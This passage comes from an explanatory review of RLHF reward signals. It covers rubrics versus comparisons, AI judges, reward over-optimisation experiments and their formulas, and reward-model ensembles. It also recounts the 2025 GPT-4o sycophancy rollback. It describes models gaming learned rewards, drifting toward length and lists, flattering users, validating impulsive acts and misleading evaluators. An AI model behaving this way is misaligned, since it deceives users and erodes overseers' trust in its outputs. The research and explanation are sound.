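Harvey's rubrics may also have been a poor test of rubrics in general. When Yang and colleagues compared answers at different levels criterion by criterion, both answers received the same points about three quarters of the time. The criteria may have emphasised completeness and covered depth and judgement less, as they did in the five rubrics that the team examined closely. More lawyers using the same rubric would not fix that, because they would all be scoring the same things. The rubrics' age is a less likely explanation. Criteria from 2024 could be too easy for a 2026 model, but the lawyers' total scores were spread over the whole range, so most answers were not close to full marks.

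Rubrics have advantages that this experiment did not measure. A preference records which answer won but not why. With a rubric, a lawyer who disputes a score can point to the criterion responsible, and the developer can correct it and rescore every answer. Developers can also use a rubric to score any number of new answers to the same question, and ClinAlign reused its physicians' principles for new questions.

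There is also some evidence that rubrics make good training signals. Yang and colleagues cite *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on checklists followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. They also cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in which rubrics did better in medicine and science than an AI judge's single overall rating. The second result is only weak evidence about pairwise comparisons, since an overall rating is a different kind of label. Much of the research on rubrics also assumes that one can generate good criteria from a reference answer, but in law the reference answer is often in dispute.

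JudgmentBench does not show which labels train the better model, because Yang and colleagues trained no models. The length result is a reason not to assume that comparisons would do better. A reward model trained on these preferences could easily learn to reward length, and reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards longer answers. The team suggests fitting one reward model to the lawyers' preferences and another to their rubric scores, then testing both on new tasks.

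### Replacing the lawyer with an AI judge

Using AI feedback in place of human preferences goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of new answers under the same principles, and its choices replaced human labels on which answer was less harmful. People still compared answers for helpfulness. The principles were broad enough for almost anyone to apply, but judging legal drafting also requires some knowledge of the law.

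AI judges are cheaper than lawyers. Lambert's figure of less than one cent per label is under a thousandth of JudgmentBench's $15.80, although long legal documents and a strong model would raise the AI price. The accuracy of AI judges is harder to assess. Yang and colleagues gave the lawyers' tasks to eight AI judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better with comparisons than with rubrics. The table shows the win rates for five of them.

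| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

These results don't show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than lawyers do. An earlier Claude model wrote the answers, so the two models may share an idea of what "excellent" means, and counting words would still give a higher win rate.

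Penalties made GPT-5.4's rubric scores worse than chance. It gave excellent answers an average of 10.3 positive points and deducted 3.0, for a net score of 7.3. It gave intermediate answers 9.4 and deducted 1.9, for a net score of 7.5. Perhaps GPT-5.4 penalised too readily, but longer answers also have more room for errors, so some of the penalties may have been deserved.

OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the lawyers more than GPT-5.4 did. The order implied by its comparisons had a mean rank correlation of 0.611 with the lawyers' order, compared with 0.375 for GPT-5.4. But surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings also predicted the smaller model's choices better than they predicted the lawyers' or GPT-5.4's, so some of its agreement with the lawyers may come from relying on the same surface features as they did.

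AI judges seem more dependable on legal questions with a known answer. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese-language legal tasks, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better answer 86.9% of the time, and 91.8% when it could also see a reference answer. The best models trained specifically as reward models reached about 78%. Legal training did not help much either. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 74.7%, slightly below a general model of the same size.

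These accuracies probably overstate how well the AI judges perform. Annotators wrote rubrics from the reference answers, and a commercial model used the rubrics to score candidate answers that a simple rule could not score. Huang and colleagues then selected pairs with a clear gap in score and kept only those on which a human checker agreed with the automatic choice. This removed many of the cases in which an AI judge and a person would disagree. Even on the remaining pairs, two people judging a 5% sample blind agreed only 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties.

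Reference answers were also less useful for writing tasks. When given one, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 became more accurate overall, but its accuracy on legal writing fell from 71.8% to 66.5%. A sentencing question may have one correct result, but a defence pleading can be drafted well in many ways that don't resemble the reference.

### When experts barely agree

Research proposals are harder still to judge, because nobody knows how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

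At first the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that a researcher had discussed and was strongly confident about. They also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another expert would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

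Such filtering takes a lot of expert time. The schedule allowed each researcher 30 minutes per group of three proposals, including discussion. With four researchers for each of the 45 groups, that comes to 90 hours, or nearly an hour for every pair in the final test, whereas a JudgmentBench comparison took about two minutes.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time with the most reasoning and 48% with the least. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5 barely did better than chance. The other models, including the newer Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, did not.

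Baig and colleagues identified two errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being instructed not to. When the team removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

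A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The objection seems right about the labels, since ten minutes is not long to assess a research plan. It is less clear that more time would help the models, because only Fable 5 consistently improved with more reasoning.

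Models do much better when they are scored on experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models and 24 human experts chose experiments to solve fixed research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Designing experiments with feedback is a different task from choosing between untested proposals, so the two results are compatible. But Sherburn's finding makes it harder to read a low TASTE score as proof of poor research judgement. Either the model or the researchers may be wrong about the proposals, and only carrying out the research would show which.

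## Reward models tested against a stand-in for human judgement

To find out when a learned reward stops matching human preferences, someone has to keep judging the policy's answers during training. Lawyers and physicians would be far too expensive, and even ordinary annotators would be costly, because detecting a small change in quality takes many comparisons. Most experiments on over-optimisation therefore replace the human with a large reward model, called the gold model.

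The gold model first labels pairs of answers. A smaller reward model learns from those labels, as it would from human ones, and the researchers optimise a policy against the smaller model's score. In these experiments, the gold model's score counts as true quality by definition. It also takes little compute, so the researchers calculate it for the policy's answers at every stage and can see where the two scores diverge.

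### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took prompts from the InstructGPT project and used its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred, and the team kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. The learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO.

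The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gain R in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are found by fitting the curves to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off.

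Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1).

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a gain of one standard deviation. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats corresponds to drawing about 147 answers. Drawing six gives about three quarters of the peak gain. Drawing 1,000 loses about 5% of the peak gain, drawing 60,000 loses a third, and drawing about 24 million returns the gold score to its starting value. With these values, going moderately past the peak mostly wastes computing time.

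Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling can, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas that of best-of-n sampling grows only with log n. In *Lecture 9* of the course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n sampling in these experiments. Both the gains and the later losses appeared at higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning, so the same divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

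The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A learned model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest of ten answers. Of 100 answers, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado sentence −0.34 and the sponge 0.48, so this prompt shows over-optimisation as the theory describes it. Of 30,000 answers, the learned model scored a definition of a pothole highest, and the gold model also scored it above the sponge. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as an improvement, though a person would surely disagree.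 Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this second kind of error, the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β declined. A small decline in β can change the peak substantially because β appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

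More data also helped, though the constants changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. The 1,530 preferences that the lawyers supplied for JudgmentBench would fall below the 2,000-comparison threshold, but that threshold may well be lower today, since current reward models start from much better language models than the GPT-3 series.

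The larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster, at least across the two sizes compared. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the learned and gold scores was about the same.

More surprisingly, a higher KL penalty raised the learned score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. Lambert still calls the penalty the main control in practice. That is compatible with the experimental result, because stopping early helps when training would otherwise run past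 the peak in the gold score. However, it is hard to know where that peak is without a gold model.

### Why noise alone cannot make the curve fall

Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant to distinguish several ways this can happen.

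Regressional Goodhart is the simplest. Suppose the learned score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, where both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among answers with a learned score of s, the average quality is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope from regressing the quality, X, on the score, X + Z, where Z is the noise. Its numerator is Var(X) because the noise is unrelated to the quality. If the noise has half the variance of the quality, the fraction is two thirds, so answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2. Picking the highest score partly selects for favourable noise, so the chosen answers are on average worse than their scores.

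They still get better as the score rises, because the fraction is always positive. Noise of this kind can make the gold curve flatter than the learned one but cannot make it turn down. The observed fall must therefore come from noise that breaks the assumptions, for instance by having more extreme values than a normal distribution, or from another kind of error.

Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy can then write answers that are harmfully long. On this reading, noise explains much of the early gap between the slopes of the learned and gold curves, and extremal errors explain most of β. Averaging several reward models may cancel noise,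 but it will not correct extremal errors if the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### The returns to more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how results depend on the amount of data, a relation that Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe neatly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their learned reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each model could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

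The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M explained 99.0%, which is no real difference, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The square root had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger models with noiseless labels. The results are therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

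The theory behind it treats RLHF as a selection problem. Imagine a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards come independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The gold model compares M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. A starting policy that ignores the rewards earns μ on average. A policy that uses the comparisons and stays within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most

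σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof finds one limit from K and another from M. For K, it uses an inequality that also follows from the derivation of the optimal RLHF policy. For any quantity f, the new policy's average of f, minus its KL divergence from the old policy, cannot exceed the logarithm of the old policy's average of exp(f). Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Therefore

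t × gain − K ≤ t²σ²/2

and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every positive t, so the tightest bound comes from the t that minimizes the right-hand side. That value is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a bound of σ√(2K).

For M, note that M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among the suitable answers that appear in the pairs, or zero if none is positive. There are at most 2pM such answers on average. Now exp(tZ) equals either 1 or the value of exp(t(R − μ)) for one of these answers, so it is no larger than 1 plus the sum of all those values. Its average is then at most 1 + 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, the exponential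 of an average is never more than the average of the exponential, so

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and its minimum is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold, so the lower one applies.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and p√M are large, even if the labels are noisy. The developer does this by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers.

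The formula gives a rough idea of what ClinAlign might gain from ten times the 7,034 comparisons its physicians made. The table assumes that K is large enough that the amount of data is the limiting factor.

| Chance that an answer suits a prompt | Ceiling with 7,034 comparisons | Ceiling with 70,340 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 4.37σ | 4.87σ | 11% |
| p = 0.01 | 3.15σ | 3.81σ | 21% |

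At ClinAlign's $2.16 per example, the additional data would cost about $137,000. Under the formula, ten times as much data also justifies optimising further by at most log 10, or about 2.3, nats of KL divergence.

The theory makes the strong assumption that a comparison is informative only about the two answers in it, but in the experiment every test prompt was new, and the reward models succeeded by recognising features that good answers share. The parameter p is meant to represent this generalisation. Nobody has measured p, although the table shows that it affects the result. The gold scores were not normally distributed either. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

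The theory also predicts that further optimisation may stop helping but will do no harm on average, because its reward model assigns each answer the average reward that the comparisons imply. Real reward models are not so well calibrated. The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy. It selected among existing answers, or reweighted them to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. It added data mainly by adding prompts, so a developer who collected more opinions on the same prompts might see a different curve.

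### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, avoid the problem. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

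With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Under the looser constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models over-optimised almost at once, whereas the largest model trained with IPO hardly over-optimised. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but their formula for best-of-n sampling, which is quadratic in d, would have fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that any particular equation describes the curve.

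The cause differs slightly from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss depends only on how much the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer in each comparison relative to the other answer. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. A policy that gives the first two answers half the probability each fits these data perfectly, but so does one that gives them tiny, equal shares and nearly all the probability to the third, which no annotator has endorsed.

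Length was one of the features that the policies exploited. Correcting for it changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. A developer could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implied rewards predicted people's preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

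### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

Using several reward models should expose an error that only one of them makes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The last two are pessimistic because they lower the reward when the models disagree.

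Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, because one model gave it a 6. If the lowest score is used instead, the second answer wins by 1.5 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the variance of 4 reduces the first answer's reward from 2 to 0, so the second answer wins again.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, but also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling, the pessimistic rewards led to no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Simply averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, preventing over-optimisation required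 a KL penalty of 0.01 for the pessimistic rewards and 0.2 for a single reward model. The larger penalty noticeably reduced the gold score.

Results with real human preferences were less encouraging. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a Google study, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They started from five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, and fine-tuned each one five times. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their top score to different answers more than half the time.

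That disagreement made ensembles useful. The team measured win rates over the starting policy for best-of-n sampling of summaries, using a larger reward model trained on the same human labels as the judge. A single reward model produced a win rate of 85.3%, an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from different runs reached 90%. When the team used a separate language model as the judge, it found more over-optimisation, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same data can miss the errors it is supposed to detect. An earlier test at Anthropic may have had the same weakness. Researchers split their human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to check a policy trained with the other.

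Some errors persisted in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. The annotators had given no sign of wanting more lists, which made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Three of the five reward models individually pushed the policy towards lists, and so did the ensemble. In other tasks, summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference and lost most of their numbers when the reward was factual accuracy.

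Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much such shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If J reward models have errors of equal size and the average correlation between them is ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of additional models would bring this above 2.

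A developer also cannot find the shared error by looking for disagreement among the models. If all five overrate lists by the same amount, their scores match those that accurate models would give if lists really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot distinguish the two cases using the scores alone. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or an automatic check of correctness.

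Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the trained policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the ideal policy's true reward approaches the level it would reach by optimising the models' average score. The errors vanish in the limit if that average is right, but the policy will optimise any bias that remains in it.

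Their analysis also shows why a weak KL penalty is so risky, because the exponential in the formula for the ideal policy applies to errors in the reward too. An error of 1 multiplies the answer's odds by 2.7 when the penalty coefficient is 1, but by about 22,000 when it is 0.1. In practice, training does not reach this ideal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the reward that several methods achieved for a given KL divergence, and found best-of-n sampling close to the theoretical maximum and PPO and DPO well below it. This is another reason not to apply the 2.3-nat rule directly to PPO, since much of its KL divergence may come from changes that don't increase the reward.

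Recent work has made pessimism more systematic, but it still depends on disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution instead of a single score, and a formula that derives the reward to optimise from that distribution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the lowest-score rule to DPO by training several policies and taking the smallest of the rewards they imply. Both should help when the reward is uncertain and the model's output reflects that uncertainty. They may not help when models share an error, as they did with the lists in Google's experiment.

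### Fresh labels during training

New human labels can correct a shared error because annotators can reject the lists. In online RLHF, developers regularly collect such labels and retrain the reward model each time.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If every round behaves like the first, and the distances add up, the total gain is

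k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of the new labels. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, moving from one round to four adds 0.25 × 4 × log 4, or about 1.4 standard deviations of the gold score. The α term stays the same, so the new labels do not reduce the effect of ordinary noise.

This estimate is probably too optimistic. Under the same assumptions, the maximum gain from training is proportional to k, so ten rounds would allow ten times the improvement of one. No real task has unlimited room for improvement, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become short enough, though they did not test it.

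The cost of each round has led researchers to seek the same benefit without new human labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) retrain the reward model on the original comparisons during policy training, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. They report significantly better policies than standard RLHF in summarisation and chat. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) instead uses self-supervision to update the reward model on the policy's current answers. Reweighting makes better use of old labels but can do little about kinds of answer they don't cover. Self-supervision does cover new answers, but without outside evidence it seems unlikely to correct the reward model's consistent errors.

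Developers could also collect human labels for the answers where they are most useful, such as those on which the models in an ensemble disagree. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which this did no better than choosing answers at random. That fits Afrin and Shihab's own result, since disagreement is a poor guide to errors that all the models share.

Even unlimited labelling cannot help with good answers that the policy never produces. To find such answers, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proposes a bonus for exploring unfamiliar ones. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that fits the reward model to the comparisons while favouring rewards under which some policy would score very well. Both methods are optimistic, whereas pessimistic methods steer the policy away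 from answers whose value is uncertain. Optimism makes sense while annotators are still available to reject the bad answers it finds, but once the labelling budget has run out, it makes sense to switch to pessimism.

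## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives OpenAI more human labels than any annotation budget could buy. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, included a new reward based on those ratings. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or unwise.

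OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication.

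OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, was more cautious. It said the update had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

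### How a new signal can change the winner

OpenAI's accounts give no formula, but the simplest way to combine several rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

If the weights add up to 1, giving weight to a new signal takes it from the others.

Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a business whose figures don't add up. To use invented numbers, an answer that praises the plan scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on predicted user approval. An answer that points out the mistake scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted approval.

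| Weights (main / approval) | Agreeable answer | Corrective answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Changing the weights changes which answer wins, even though each answer's scores stay the same. If w is the weight on approval, the corrective answer gets a total reward of 0.9 − 0.5w and the agreeable one gets 0.6 + 0.3w, so they tie at w = 0.375. Training then magnifies the difference in reward. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the ideal policy gives the corrective answer 80% of the time with the first weights and 27% with the second.

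In the same example, two changes can each pass a test alone but fail it together. Raising the approval weight from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the corrective answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.69. Suppose a second change, such as adding memory, lets the agreeable answer mention the user's past successes, which raises its main score from 0.6 to 0.7. If the approval weight stays at 0.2, the corrective answer still wins, 0.80 to 0.74. With both changes, the agreeable answer wins, 0.76 to 0.75.

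A signal's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If the main reward for nearly every answer falls between 0.7 and 0.8 while approval ranges from 0 to 1, approval will determine which answer scores higher in most comparisons, even at a weight of 0.2.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, checked its safety, had experienced staff talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. Results on the test questions were generally good. The safety checks that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

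The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model ought to have done well because it had just been trained on such clicks. Users also tend to rate an answer when they read it, before they see the results of any bad decision it encouraged.

Some expert testers did say that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good numbers. It released the model and later said that this had been the wrong call. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because a company that blocked an update over every vague complaint from a tester would release few updates.

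OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try some models on volunteers first, and announce small updates. These steps should help to catch a bad model, but they don't stop training from producing one. To address that, OpenAI had promised in its first account to change training and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure than a click. A later reward for playful style caused a different problem.

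### Is the fault in the reward model or in the judgements?

A larger reward model or more click data may correct errors in predicting people's clicks, but even a perfect model of those clicks will reward flattery if people approve of it. The experiments with gold models left out this second problem.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found early evidence of a bias towards sycophantic answers in both human annotators and preference models. Matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer annotators preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. Claude 2's preference model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the false answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. People usually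 preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. Optimising against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between approval and correctness. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten to judge a program. After the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, though the outputs were hardly more often correct. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs.

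These are different weaknesses. Wen's evaluators were trying to find the truth and ran out of time, so more time or better tools might have helped them. A user who clicks thumbs-up because an answer is flattering may already have enough time to judge it.

More recent data suggest that people do prefer agreeable answers, but only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were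 right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because its voters judge replies to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that such votes lead to rewards that favour sycophancy more than independent labels do, because a person who believes the misconception in a prompt will tend to reward an answer that repeats it. The Meta figures are consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and instructions.

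### How a mild bias grows

Shapira and colleagues also use the formula for the ideal policy to show when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. Let m_agree be the average of its weighting factor, exp(r/β), over the reference model's agreeable answers and m_correct the average over its corrective ones. Adding up the new probabilities in each group gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m_agree / m_correct

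Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m_agree is larger. This can happen even if agreeable answers score lower on average, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every corrective answer scores 0.7, while 90% of agreeable answers score 0.5 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 1, for an average of 0.55. If the reference model agrees half the time, training with β = 1 reduces the share of agreeable answers to 47%. Training with β = 0.1 raises it to 68%, and nearly all of those answers are the charming kind.

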